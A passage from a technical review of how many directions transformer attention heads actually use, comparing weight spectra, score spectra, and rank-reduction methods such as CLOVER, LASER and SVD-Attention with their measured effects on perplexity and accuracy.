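The QK matrices of these models need 38 to 75 directions to reach 90%, which is 5 to 25 times as many as the scores on real text need. The 90% rank of the scores varies little between passages, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2. However, all five passages come from famous old English books that were very probably in the models' training data.

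The small number of tokens does not explain the low ranks. Independent random queries and keys for 256 tokens would give a participation ratio of about 43 when d_h is 64 and about 64 when d_h is 128, whereas a head whose top direction holds 41% of the sum of squared singular values has a participation ratio below 6.

A flat QK spectrum can produce concentrated scores because the text affects the scores twice, through the queries and through the keys. Suppose two channels have equal strength, but tokens vary ten times as much along the directions read by the first as along those read by the second. The first channel then contributes 100 times as much to the scores, and 10,000 times as much to the squared total used to compute a threshold rank.

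The number of strong directions seems to be nearly independent of the head dimension d_h, but the number of weak ones grows with it. Between the two LLaMA models, the 99% rank rises from 23 to 39. So Lee is only partly right that doubling d_h roughly doubles the rank of the weights but leaves the rank of the scores at 10 or 11. The two models with 64-dimensional heads also have different 90% ranks, 2 and 8, so they give no single baseline for the comparison.

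Part of the concentration probably comes from attention sinks. Many heads give the first token of a text a high score whatever the query, and a column of uniformly high scores counts as one direction. In *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, Lee (2026) plots a head of LLaMA-3.2-1B in which the first token scores 6.1 above the row average, while tokens score themselves only 1.5 above it. A head can therefore have a dominant score direction that depends little on the content of the text.

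Lee's centred matrix also makes the rank look lower because it includes scores for later tokens, which the model never uses. The causal mask in these models lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The companion paper compares the two versions of the matrix in three small models. With later tokens included, ten directions capture 94% of the squared total and twenty capture 98%. Without them, ten capture 85% and twenty capture 92%. The 90% rank is therefore between 10 and 20 on average for the scores the model uses, and between 5 and 10 for the full matrix.

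Lee attributes this gap to the different constants subtracted from each row. Those constants can raise the rank by at most one, so the empty upper triangle is a more likely cause. A square matrix of ones has rank 1, but replacing everything above the diagonal with zeros gives it full rank. The masked figure is therefore somewhat too pessimistic, because a practical approximation would not have to reproduce the zeros.

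Either way, the scores are low-rank but not sparse. Keeping the 20 largest entries in each row captures 54% of the sum of squared scores, while keeping 20 singular directions captures 98%.

### What the remaining directions do to attention

Capturing 90% of the squared scores is not the same as getting 90% of the attention right. Lee proves a bound on the damage from keeping only the top r directions. Add up the absolute changes in a row's attention weights. This total can never exceed the largest change in any of the row's scores, and so

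total change ≤ (β / √L) × (σ_{r+1} + σ_{r+2} + …)

Here L is the number of tokens, and the σ values are the singular values of the deleted directions. The factor β/√L is an upper limit on the squared entries of the singular vectors, and it is small when every direction spreads over many tokens. At 256 tokens, Lee found a median β between 2.5 and 5.6 and a maximum of 14. A β of 14 means that one token accounts for up to 87.5% of a singular vector's squared length, as a strong attention sink would produce.

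The bound is correct but too loose to be useful here. With a β of 2.5 and 2% of the squared total deleted, its value is at least 5.7 times the typical size of a centred score, while the total change can't exceed 2. The bound can therefore be informative only if typical scores are below about 0.35. Lee also says that it tightens as texts get longer because of the √L, but the singular values also grow with the text, so the bound doesn't necessarily tighten.

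The measured errors are more informative. The table converts Lee's measurements to the share of attention that moves to a different token, which is half of the total change, and gives ranges across the five models.

| Directions kept | Attention moved, average row | Attention moved, worst row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16–23% | 45–66% |
| 20 | 9–15% | 26–42% |
| 40 | 3–7% | 8–20% |

Ten directions capture at least 90% of the squared scores in every model, but deleting the rest moves about a fifth of the attention in an average row and about half in the worst one. Softmax is exponential, so an error of 1 in a single score changes that token's weight relative to the others by a factor of 2.7, and such errors affect the largest weights most. A head that meets the 90% criterion with 10 directions needs about 40 before its attention pattern is nearly right, and even then some rows are noticeably off.

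These are errors in one head's attention weights. They don't show how much the head's output changes, which also depends on the values, or how errors in many layers combine.

### One text and many texts

For heads with 128 dimensions, the counts so far are about 70 from the weights and about 10 from one text. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) reports counts in between. Xie, Wen and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B on 200 samples from the Pile, a large collection of training text, with 50 each from arXiv papers, GitHub code, court opinions and PubMed. For each head, they stacked the queries from all the samples into one matrix and the keys into another. Both matrices typically needed 50 to 60 directions to reach 90% of the squared total, with slightly fewer for keys than for queries.

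| Level | Matrix | Models | 90% rank out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | QK matrix | LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B, Mistral-7B | 66–75 |
| Corpus | Queries or keys from 200 samples | Qwen3-0.6B | 50–60 |
| One text | Centred scores for 256 tokens | LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B, Mistral-7B | 10–11 |

The drop from the second row to the third may occur because each text uses only a few directions, and different texts use different ones. Suppose the keys of each of twelve texts vary along ten directions. The pooled keys have rank 10 if all the texts use the same ten, but rank 120 if every text uses a different ten. A spectrum computed from pooled data cannot show which texts use which directions.

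Lee interprets the results to mean that a head keeps all its directions available because it has to handle many kinds of text. In this interpretation, the best low-rank projection changes with every context, so no fixed projection could exploit the low rank. However, Lee's experiment counts the directions each text uses but does not compare them between texts, so five passages that each need 10 directions could all need the same 10.

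The pooled figure suggests that they don't, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because the figure comes from another model and describes queries and keys separately, while the single-text figure describes scores. Scores have more concentrated spectra than queries or keys, because a direction that is weak in both is even weaker in their product. Suppose the squared singular values of the queries and of the keys both fall off geometrically, at a rate that gives each a 90% rank of 55. If their strong directions line up, the scores have a 90% rank of only about 28. In this example, about 60% of the drop from 55 to the single-text figure of 10 or 11 would occur even if the directions didn't change from text to text. The separate spectra also depend partly on the head's internal basis, as the spectra of W_Q and W_K do.

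Xie and colleagues' main experiment gives some indirect support to Lee's account. They trained a version of Qwen3-0.6B in which each query and key keeps only its 16 largest coordinates out of 128 and sets the others to zero. Its perplexity was 4.81, close to the ordinary model's 4.66, while a model with 64-dimensional queries and keys reached 6.03. Different tokens kept different coordinates, and heads used the 128 coordinates almost evenly overall. A head can evidently work with few coordinates per token if they can come from a larger set. But this model was trained with that restriction, and ordinary heads may not behave the same way.

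*KV-CoRE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pools keys over whole datasets in seven models and reports the entropy effective rank as a fraction of its maximum, averaged over layers. On English instructions, code and medical questions, the averages for keys lie between 0.34 and 0.60 in six of the models. The figures for the seventh, LLaMA-2-7B, are much lower, but they are hard to trust because the printed average for its value vectors is below all five of the numbers being averaged.

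Chen and colleagues join the keys of all the heads in a layer before computing the spectrum, so most of their figures don't describe single heads. Gemma-2B is an exception because each of its layers has only one set of keys, with 256 dimensions. Its fraction of 0.60 corresponds to an effective rank of about 153. Even on a large and varied sample, the effective rank of this model's keys is well below the 256 that a flat spectrum would give, but far above 10.

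The fraction also depends on the text. In Qwen3-4B, the fraction for keys is 0.42 to 0.43 across the English datasets but 0.34 to 0.38 on questions in 14 other languages, with Arabic lowest. Chen and colleagues suggest that languages with little training data use fewer directions. That may explain the differences among the 14 languages, since those questions all come from the same benchmark. But the gap between them and English could equally reflect the kind of text, because the English datasets contain longer and more varied material than short questions about documents.

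### Shuffled text and random keys

A low rank on real text is evidence about language only if other inputs give a higher rank. Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, tested this for keys in nine GPT-2 and Pythia models, using 150 sequences of 128 tokens from Wikipedia articles. After subtracting the average key, Balasubramanian measured the share of the keys' total squared length that lies in the top eight directions of each sequence. One control replaces the keys with random Gaussian vectors, and the other shuffles the tokens within each sequence. The shuffle presumably happens before the model reads the text, because reordering finished key vectors could not change their singular values.

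| Model | Real text | Shuffled text | Random keys | Real minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.774 | 0.514 | 0.294 | 0.260 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.737 | 0.415 | 0.294 | 0.322 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.294 | 0.066 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.753 | 0.539 | 0.262 | 0.214 |

The top eight of 64 directions would hold 12.5% of a flat spectrum, but they hold 29% for random keys because 128 tokens are too few to fill 64 directions evenly. The baseline for real text is therefore 29%, and the top eight directions hold far more than that in every model.

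Pythia 160M has the most concentrated keys of all nine models, but their concentration is 0.885 on real text and still 0.819 on shuffled text. Only about a tenth of the excess over random keys depends on word order, compared with nearly three quarters in GPT-2 XL. The gap between real and shuffled text widens with model size in the GPT-2 family. It is also larger in the bigger Pythia models than in the smallest, although the Pythia models are harder to compare because their head dimensions differ.

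Shuffled text contains the same words, and the model processes them with the same trained weights. The concentration that remains after shuffling is therefore a real property of the keys, but it doesn't depend on how a sentence or an argument fits together. It could come from the passage's vocabulary, or from a few directions along which keys vary whatever the input. In the second case, the same directions would dominate in every text, which is the opposite of Lee's account. Lee's score measurements don't include a shuffled-text control, so it isn't known how much of their low rank would remain after shuffling.

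Balasubramanian measured these Pythia keys before the rotary step (RoPE), which roughly halves the share of the single strongest direction but barely changes the share of the top eight. In Lee's results, GPT-2's top direction holds 72% of the squared total, against 41 to 46% in the other four models. The absence of RoPE may help explain this difference, since GPT-2 is the only one of the five without it, but GPT-2 is also the oldest and differs in many other ways.

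### Longer texts

Longer text uses more directions, but the number grows slowly. In Lee's companion paper, the top 20 directions of the centred scores hold 98% of the squared total at 256 tokens and 96% at 512 to 1,024 tokens. *Spectral Degeneration* likewise found that the stable rank and the entropy effective rank of GPT-2's scores stay moderate as passages from Wikipedia get longer. Li and Yao contrast this with growth in proportion to length, which could not continue for long anyway because a GPT-2 head's scores cannot exceed rank 64.

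The gap between the strongest and weakest key directions also narrows as the text grows. Lee reports that the largest singular value of GPT-2's keys is typically 49 times the smallest at 256 tokens and 24 times at 1,024. Most of this change is probably due to better sampling, since the ratio for random keys would fall from about 3 to 1.7, nearly as large a relative drop. The finite ratios confirm that the keys of a single text extend into all 64 dimensions, though unevenly.

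None of these experiments goes beyond 1,024 tokens, while current models accept texts at least a hundred times as long. A long input can contain several documents on different subjects. If each document adds new directions, the rank for one context should rise towards the pooled figure. If all texts share the same strong directions, the rank should level off early. Measuring it at 100,000 tokens would therefore help decide between the two readings of the single-text results.

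### Values and attention outputs

Values use more of their dimensions than keys do. In the six models with consistent figures from Chen and colleagues, the fraction for values on English text is between 0.45 and 0.88, and it is higher than the fraction for keys in every model. In Qwen3-4B, it is 0.72 for values and 0.42 for keys. The Gemma-2B figure is again for a single set of values, which has an effective rank of about 226 out of 256. The information a head can copy from a text is therefore much more varied than the information it uses to set its attention weights.

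The vectors that attention layers write to the residual stream are less varied than the residual stream itself or the output of the MLP (the other main type of layer in a transformer). Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million of these attention vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted their average. The entropy effective rank was about 60% of the model's width of 4,096, compared with about 90% for the residual stream and for the MLP output. They found the same contrast in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models and on several datasets.

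Other measures give similar results. About a quarter of the singular values of the attention output are less than 1% of the largest, while none are that small for the MLP output or the residual stream. Wang and colleagues also replaced the attention output with only its strongest components. Keeping 39% of the dimensions recovered 99% of the prediction quality lost by deleting the output entirely. The same recovery required 95% of the dimensions for the MLP output and 97% for the residual stream.

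To find the cause, Wang and colleagues split the output's variance along each direction into two factors: how much the combined head results vary before the output projection, and how much the projection amplifies or shrinks them. Variance along the strongest output directions follows the first factor. The steep decline among the weakest directions comes mainly from the second, so the output weights compress the result further.

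These figures describe whole layers, so they don't give the rank of each head's OV matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, and each can write to at most 128 directions. That adds up to 4,096, the width of the residual stream, so the layer can reach full rank only if no two heads overlap. An effective rank of 60% could mean that each head writes to about 77 directions of its own. It could also mean that every head uses all 128 but shares many of them with other heads, the explanation Wang and colleagues favour. Heads that attend almost entirely to the first token may also lower the figure, because they write nearly the same vector every time and subtracting the average removes it. Deciding between these explanations would require a separate spectrum for each head's output.

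## Removing the smallest singular values

A spectrum gives the strength of each direction in a head, but not how much the model's predictions depend on it. One can test this directly by deleting the weakest directions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. *CLOVER* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for both products in every head of GPT-2 XL, using only the weights to choose which directions to delete.

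### How CLOVER works

CLOVER starts from the singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K = U S Vᵀ. It keeps the r largest singular values and deletes the rest. It then splits what remains into two new factors with r rows each:

new W_Q = S_r U_rᵀ

new W_K = V_rᵀ

The product of the new query and key matrices is the best rank-r approximation of the original QK matrix. The OV matrix is factored the same way, with V_rᵀ as the new value matrix and U_r S_r as the new output matrix. If r equals d_h, the model's output does not change. If r is half of d_h, the head needs half as many weights, and the model stores half as many numbers per token for its keys and values.

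Meng and colleagues compare this with "vanilla" pruning, which skips the decomposition. Coordinate k of the query is multiplied only by coordinate k of the key, so the QK matrix is a sum of d_h terms, one per coordinate. Vanilla pruning deletes the coordinates with the smallest weights.

### The damage to GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, 25 heads per layer and a head dimension of 64. Its perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, is 14.78. The table gives the perplexity after cutting every layer by the same share. The last two columns show the results after fine-tuning the cut model's attention layers on 131 million tokens of web text.

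| Cut | Directions left per head | Singular directions cut | Coordinates cut | Singular, fine-tuned | Coordinates, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 56 | 15.89 | 33.76 | 15.77 | 16.38 |
| 25% | 48 | 17.45 | 78.36 | 16.05 | 17.07 |
| 37.5% | 40 | 20.95 | 159.4 | 16.48 | 18.14 |
| 50% | 32 | 35.12 | 338.9 | 17.13 | 19.02 |
| 62.5% | 24 | 85.25 | 538.5 | 18.40 | 21.44 |
| 75% | 16 | 187.4 | 708.8 | 20.99 | 27.22 |

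Deleting the weakest eight directions of each head raises perplexity by 7.5%, so these directions are not idle. Deleting further directions, eight at a time, raises the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss that training minimizes, by 0.07, 0.09, 0.18, 0.52, 0.89 and 0.79. Many directions each matter a little, and the loss then climbs steeply from around half the head dimension, with no clear boundary between used and unused rank.

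The curve also suggests that removing the directions beyond a matrix's 90% threshold rank can still hurt the model. In the smaller GPT-2 model, the median QK matrix has a 90% threshold rank of 49 out of 64. If GPT-2 XL is similar, keeping 48 directions preserves roughly 90% of each matrix, yet perplexity rises by 18%. Part of the reason is that the experiment cuts all 1,200 heads at once, so each layer works on input that earlier layers have already distorted. A single head could presumably lose more directions without much effect.

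Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* that increasing the head dimension of softmax attention gives diminishing returns, especially on long inputs. The gentle start of the curve fits that result, although the theorem is about what attention can express, not what trained heads use.

After half of the directions are removed, fine-tuning lowers perplexity from 35.12 to 17.13. Training only the small r × r matrix between each pair of new factors, plus the biases, lowers it to 17.71, so the remaining directions mostly needed recombining. Rank 32 is evidently enough for a model about 16% worse than the original. The loss due to the lower rank itself may be smaller, because fine-tuning also seems to do some harm. After a 12.5% cut, perplexity rose from 15.45 at 66 million tokens of fine-tuning to 15.77 at 131 million. The comparison doesn't include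 an unpruned model fine-tuned in the same way, which would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the change of training text.

The paper's abstract reports that cutting 70% of the QK dimensions with CLOVER does about as much damage as cutting 8% of the original coordinates. That comparison ranks singular values across the whole model, so some layers lose much more than others. With equal cuts in every layer, the nearest match in the table is 50% with CLOVER against 12.5% of the original coordinates. If both figures are right, layers differ greatly in the rank they need, and an average hides much of the variation that a compression method could exploit.

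### Spare rank and awkward coordinates

Both models have 32 directions per head and differ only in which rank-32 matrix replaces the original, so the gap between 35.12 and 338.9 can't be a measure of unused rank.

Three artificial heads with two coordinates each show how such a gap can arise. The error is the sum of squared differences from the original matrix's entries, divided by the sum of the original matrix's squared entries.

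| Singular values | Coordinates | Error from deleting one coordinate | Error from deleting the weakest singular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | Each carries half of the strong direction | 25% | 0% |
| 4 and 4 | At right angles | 50% | 50% |
| 4 and 4 | Skewed | 100% | 50% |

Only one direction in the top head contributes, so the head has spare rank. This is visible only after the decomposition, because the two coordinates look equally useful. The bottom head has no spare rank. Its two coordinates contain large parts that cancel when added, so deleting one coordinate leaves the other's large part uncancelled. CLOVER beats coordinate pruning on both heads, but its success indicates spare rank only in the top one.

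Since a head's internal basis is largely arbitrary, deleting coordinates would do more damage than deleting the weakest singular directions even if every direction were essential. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for much of the gap. In the smaller GPT-2, the weakest 24 of 64 singular directions hold about 20% of a typical QK matrix's squared total. If the head's coordinates are a random rotation of its singular directions, which is what weight decay tends to produce, deleting 24 coordinates removes somewhat over a third of the total, not quite twice as much. Yet in GPT-2 XL, deleting 24 coordinates raises the logarithm of perplexity by 2.38, nearly seven times the 0.35 increase from deleting 24 singular directions.

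The kind of error probably matters as much as its size. CLOVER leaves a head's strongest channels unchanged. Under a random rotation, each coordinate carries a little of every channel, so deleting 24 of 64 coordinates reduces the strength of even the most important channel by more than a third. This weakens the head's main function in every layer. Fine-tuning can restore the lost strength without adding rank, and it brings the coordinate-pruned model down from 338.9 to 19.02.

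Deleting singular directions at random would more cleanly separate the effect of the basis from that of the uneven spectrum. The deleted directions would still be perpendicular, but they would no longer be chosen for being weak. Any advantage over coordinate pruning would come from the basis, and any further advantage from deleting the smallest singular values would come from the uneven spectrum.

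### Query-key against output-value

The GPT-2 XL table only covers cutting both products together, so it doesn't show which one tolerates cutting better. The best separate figures come from Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Meng and colleagues deleted every direction whose singular value fell below a fixed cutoff, without retraining. This removed 56% of the QK parameters and 37% of the OV parameters, or 46% overall. On a LibriSpeech recording, the resulting transcript had one error, a repeated "And", whereas pruning the same number of original coordinates produced only dots.

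This result comes from one recording, with no error rate over a test set. The 56% and 37% are also not quite comparable, because the cutoffs differed (0.005 for QK and 0.006 for OV) and the two products may have different scales. Still, the spectra that Meng and colleagues plot for several models show a similar difference, with the singular values of QK matrices falling off faster than those of OV matrices. This fits the weak evidence from weight spectra that OV matrices use their rank at least as fully as QK matrices do.

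Most of those plots show the first head of a model's first layer, where very concentrated spectra are more common than elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper by Meng and colleagues has more representative plots, which cover the QK side of all heads in the first, middle and last layers of Whisper's encoder and of the image model CLIP-ViT-bigG. In all of them, the singular values are more concentrated than the norms of the original coordinates. Some original coordinates in the CLIP model already have a norm of zero, so part of the rank is entirely unused even before a change of basis.

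### Models with rotary position encoding

CLOVER's QK step does not work on most current language models, because they use RoPE, which rotates pairs of coordinates. CLOVER's new coordinates are mixtures of the old ones, so the rotation would act on the wrong pairs. RoPE does not affect the OV step. *SVD-Attention* (2026) decomposes the unrotated QK product of Llama-2-7B, but treats the result as a diagnostic proxy. *RAP* (2026) avoids the QK problem by keeping the original coordinates and deleting whole rotation pairs.

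RoPE also makes the original coordinates less arbitrary. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) found that the query weights in three models with seven or eight billion parameters tend to be smaller for the coordinate pairs that RoPE rotates faster. Masking the low-utility coordinates barely changed accuracy on questions about long inputs, which went from 54.1% to 54.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 56.7% to 57.6% in OLMo-2-7B and from 58.7% to 57.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Some of the spare capacity in these models can therefore be found without any decomposition, at least for retrieval over long distances.

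There seems to be no curve like the one for GPT-2 XL that shows the effect of cutting both products in a recent language model using only the weights and no retraining. The later version of CLOVER includes DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which keeps the rotated part of its queries and keys separate from the rest. After fine-tuning, cutting the head dimension by 25% lowered the average score on six benchmarks from 61.5 to 59.8, and a 50% cut lowered it to 57.3.

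Meng and colleagues also tested versions of LLaMA-2-7B that they had first converted to DeepSeek's type of attention. Halving the value dimension and the unrotated key dimension changed the average from 59.8 to 59.4 in the least compressed version and from 58.7 to 59.1 in the most compressed. They retrained the model after each cut, so these results show how far its rank can be reduced with retraining, but not how much rank it used before the cut.

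In *Olica*, the closest work to an independent replication, He and Lin (2025) decomposed each head's OV product in the original LLaMA-7B. They kept the directions that mattered most on sample text rather than simply the largest, so their results don't depend on the weights alone. They also applied the same kind of score in the original coordinates, which makes the work relevant to the choice of coordinates. Both versions removed a third of the whole model's parameters, but by the paper's allocation rule, the value and output matrices lost only about 17%, or 22 of each head's 128 directions.

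Perplexity rose from 12.63 to 20.34 with the decomposition and to 20.94 without it. When what to delete is chosen well, the change of basis helps very little, at least for a light cut to the OV side. The poor results for coordinate pruning in GPT-2 XL may therefore be due partly to its crude ranking of coordinates, as well as to the coordinates themselves.

### One matrix for all heads

Before CLOVER, the best-known truncation experiment on language models was LASER (layer-selective rank reduction). In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) replaced one weight matrix in one layer with a low-rank approximation and measured the effect on question answering. LASER became known for its results on MLP layers, where removing most of a matrix's singular values sometimes made the model more accurate. The best such cut raised GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions,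 from 13% to 24%.

In GPT-J, Sharma and colleagues could remove a large share of the singular directions of a query, key, value or output matrix with little loss or gain in performance. They then dropped attention matrices from the search, so their results for other models and datasets cover only MLP matrices.

This suggests much more tolerance of rank reduction than the GPT-2 XL curve does. One reason is that LASER reduces a single matrix, so the rest of the model can compensate. Another is that the test measures recall of one-word facts. Sharma and colleagues report that where reducing a matrix's rank helped, removing the whole layer could also give better results than keeping the matrix at full rank. If a task barely needs a layer, its tolerance of a low-rank version is little evidence of the rank the layer uses for anything else.

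The larger difference is that truncating a layer's query matrix need not reduce the rank of any one head. A model file stacks the query matrices of all the heads in a layer into one matrix, which in GPT-J has 4,096 rows (16 heads with a dimension of 256). Truncating the stack to rank r restricts all the heads to the same r directions of the residual stream. Deleting 90% of the stack's directions leaves 409, and a head needs only 256 to keep its full rank. If all 16 heads read the same 256 directions, deleting 93.75% of the stack's directions would lose nothing, even if every head had full rank.

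Truncating a stack also ignores the other factor in the product. In a query stack, it may discard a direction where the query weights are small but the corresponding key weights are very large. The scale of each factor is partly arbitrary, so a head can have small query weights merely because its key weights are large.

A stacked 4,096 × 4,096 matrix stored as two factors takes up less space only if its rank is below 2,048. Saving 17% of the parameters this way means deleting about 59% of the directions, while a per-head product has to lose only 17% of them. This difference probably explains much of the perplexity of 71.01 that He and Lin got when they decomposed the value and output matrices separately, without using sample text.

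### Directions that heads share

Redundancy within a head and redundancy across heads are therefore separate properties. In *Multi-Head Attention*, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) compared them in BERT-base, an early language model with 12 heads of dimension 64 per layer. On average, the QK matrix of a single head was not low-rank. But when they multiplied the stacked query matrix by the stacked key matrix, a third of the 768 directions accounted for almost all of the sum of squared singular values. They concluded that the heads learn to attend to the same features.

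That spectrum is weaker evidence than it appears. Even with untrained weights, the top third of the directions would account for about 85% of the sum of squared singular values. The product of the stacks is also the sum of the 12 heads' QK matrices, which can cancel each other. If two heads had exactly opposite QK matrices, those matrices would add up to zero, however many directions each head used.

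Their compression experiments make the case better. Cordonnier and colleagues wrote every QK matrix in a layer as a weighted sum over one shared list of query-key direction pairs:

QK matrix of head h ≈ Σ_k m_hk q_k k_kᵀ

Here q_k and k_k are the shared directions, and m_hk is the weight that head h gives to pair k. An ordinary BERT layer is the special case with 768 pairs, where each head gives a weight of 1 to its own 64 pairs and 0 to the others. With fewer pairs, the heads have to share, but each head can still use any number of them.

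On three language tasks, BERT-base kept its performance with 512 pairs and no further training. Its average score on the GLUE language benchmark was originally 83.0. With retraining, it scored 82.5 with 384 pairs, 81.7 with 256 and 77.6 with 128. The accuracy of the image classifier DeiT-B fell from 81.7% to 80.7% with 256 of its 768 pairs and no retraining. ALBERT, which reuses a single attention layer at every depth, lost more performance. Cordonnier and colleagues suspect that this reuse forces its heads to differ more from one another.

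Sharing also did better than shrinking in translation models trained from scratch. The standard model has eight heads of dimension 64 and scored 27.40 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Cutting each head to 8 dimensions lowered the score to 26.77, while a shared list of 64 pairs, the same total, scored 27.31. A head in this model apparently needs more than 8 directions, but it can share most of them with other heads.

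Grouped-query attention already builds in some of this sharing on the key side, so current models may have less left to remove. *RAP* compared deleting rotation pairs within heads to deleting whole key-value heads along with their queries in Llama and Mistral models. With the same compression and retraining, it found no difference larger than the uncertainty of a single run.

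## Removing directions chosen with calibration data

CLOVER uses only the weights to choose which directions to delete. Several other methods run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model and use the results to decide what to delete.

In a model without RoPE, the effect of the text has a simple form. Let M be a head's QK matrix, and let X hold the residual-stream vectors of a text, one per row. Apart from the factor √d_h, the attention scores are X M Xᵀ, and their singular values are those of

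G^½ M G^½, where G = XᵀX

G measures how much the text uses each direction of the residual stream, and G^½ is the matrix whose square is G. If text used all directions equally, G would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the scores would have the same spectrum as the weights apart from scale. Deleting the smallest singular values of M amounts to assuming equal use, which calibration avoids by measuring G.

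### Scoring directions by variance

*SVD-Attention* keeps the singular directions of the QK matrix but ranks them differently. For direction k, let a_i = u_k · x_i be the component it reads from the attending token, and b_j = v_k · x_j the component it reads from the other token. The direction's score is

σ_k × √(Var(a) × Var(b))

which is its singular value times the geometric mean of the two variances. The method computes the variances across the tokens of each calibration example and averages them over examples. Each head then keeps the highest-scoring directions that together reach a set share of the total score, so different heads can end up with different ranks.

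The clearest results come from RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT with 12 layers and a head dimension of 64. The table shows the effect of cutting its last four layers (8 to 11, counting from 0) on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test. F1 measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

| Share of total score kept | Directions kept per head | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncut model | 64 | 83.01 |
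| 90% | 49 | 83.24 |
| 80% | 38 | 83.09 |
| 70% | 29 | 82.85 |

More than half of these heads' directions can be removed without retraining, with a drop of 0.16 in F1. If all 64 scores were equal, reaching 70% of the total would take 45 directions, so the scores are clearly uneven, but no small group of directions dominates the total.

Ranking directions by singular value alone can do far more damage than ranking them by the data-based score. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, cutting layers 4 to 7 at the 70% setting reduced F1 from 70.81 to 20.73 with the singular-value ranking, even though it kept about ten more directions per head. With the data-based score, F1 fell to 59.77, still a loss of 11 points. In the image classifier ViT-B, the data-based score improved accuracy over the singular-value ranking by only 0.10 to 0.74 points, with the largest gain at the heaviest cut.

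### When the queries are constant

The variance score is zero when either the keys or the queries are constant along a direction. The argument for the score is that softmax ignores any amount a direction adds equally to every key's logit. This is correct when the keys are constant, but softmax does not ignore the direction when the queries are constant and the keys vary.

Suppose a direction has a singular value of 1 and every query has a component of 3 along it. The first token's key has a component of 2, and all the other keys have 0. The direction then adds 6 to the first token's attention score for every query and nothing to the other tokens' scores. Deleting the direction would cut the first token's attention weight relative to the others by a factor of about 400. But because the queries don't vary along this direction, the method gives it a score of zero and would delete it first.

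Real heads behave somewhat like this. In the LLaMA-3.2-1B head that Lee plots, the attention sink is the strongest of several keys that score consistently high or low for all queries.

The correct formula isn't much harder. After centring each row of scores, direction k contributes σ_k a_i (b_j − b̄), where b̄ is the average of b. If every token can attend to every other, the mean square of this contribution is

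σ_k² × mean(a²) × Var(b)

The query side should use the mean square rather than the variance, because the variance leaves out the square of the average query component. That average produces a constant preference for certain keys. RoBERTa also adds the same learned bias to every token's query. This bias is not part of the QK matrix, so the score doesn't include it, but deleting a key direction can remove some of its effect on attention.

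Real queries are never perfectly constant, so the score for these directions is too low but not zero. The tiny loss in RoBERTa's last four layers suggests that the mistake did little harm there, but it could explain some of the larger losses in other layers. Rerunning the test with mean(a²) in place of Var(a) would show whether it does.

### Which layers can lose directions

*SVD-Attention* also presents the score as a way to find the layers with the most redundancy. For each model, it flags a group of layers and compares cutting them with cutting the same number of other layers, keeping the same share of the total score. For the small language model MiniLM on NewsQA, cutting the flagged layers, 9 to 11, leaves an F1 of 55.58, while cutting three other layers leaves 5.94. In Llama-2-7B, cutting layers 8 to 11 raises perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58, while cutting layers 4 to 7 raises it to 8.11.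 Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, falls from 45.30% to 44.65% when layers 8 to 11 are cut and to 40.85% when layers 4 to 7 are cut.

These comparisons show that some layers suffer much more damage than others, but they don't establish that the score can predict which ones. The paper gives no rule for using the scores to choose which layers to flag, and the flagged group is not always the one with the most directions to delete according to the score. The table shows this for ViT-B when each head keeps 90% of its total score. All 12 layers are the same size, so the compute saved is proportional to the number of directions deleted.

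| Layers cut | Compute saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81.08% |
| 0–2 | 2.47% | 77.22% |
| 3–5 | 1.09% | 77.92% |
| 6–8 (flagged) | 0.76% | 77.94% |
| 9–11 | 0.62% | 71.63% |
| All 12 | 4.94% | 47.89% |

Layers 0 to 2 lose more than three times as many directions as the flagged layers, 6 to 8, with accuracy only 0.72 points lower. By the score alone, layers 0 to 2 are the most redundant. Layers 6 to 8 stand out because accuracy was highest after cutting them, by 0.02 points. If *SVD-Attention* flagged them for that reason, the finding that they tolerate cutting best is circular.

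The number of deleted directions doesn't consistently predict the damage either. Removing directions does the most harm in the last three layers of ViT-B, which lose the fewest, but in the first four layers of the image-segmentation model DPT-Large, which lose the most. The figures for the language model DistilBERT contain an apparent error, since removing directions from layers 0 to 2 is listed as saving 0.83% of compute, but removing them from only layers 0 and 1 is listed as saving 1.79%. The smaller figure is exactly what the other entries imply for layers 4 and 5.

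In the last row of the ViT-B table, cutting all four groups at once lowers the score by 33.2 points, more than the 19.6-point total from cutting each group separately. The 29 directions that suffice in four of RoBERTa's layers might therefore be too few if every layer were limited to that many.

RoPE further complicates the Llama-2-7B result. According to the formulas in *SVD-Attention*, the new queries and keys use the head's singular directions as coordinates, and the usual rotation then acts on them. As with CLOVER, this rotates the wrong pairs. The error bound in *SVD-Attention* assumes that the coordinates haven't changed. If the experiment followed the formulas, some of the damage comes from disturbed position information and not from lost directions. Changing the coordinates while keeping all 128 directions would show how much of the damage comes from the disturbed position information.

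RoPE also weakens the argument for deleting directions along which both queries and keys are constant, because such a direction still adds an amount to the attention score that depends on the distance between tokens. *SVD-Attention* acknowledges this but treats the loss as acceptable because the amount carries no information about content. But for a head that attends to the previous token, that amount could be most of what determines where it attends.

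### The best low-rank approximation of the scores

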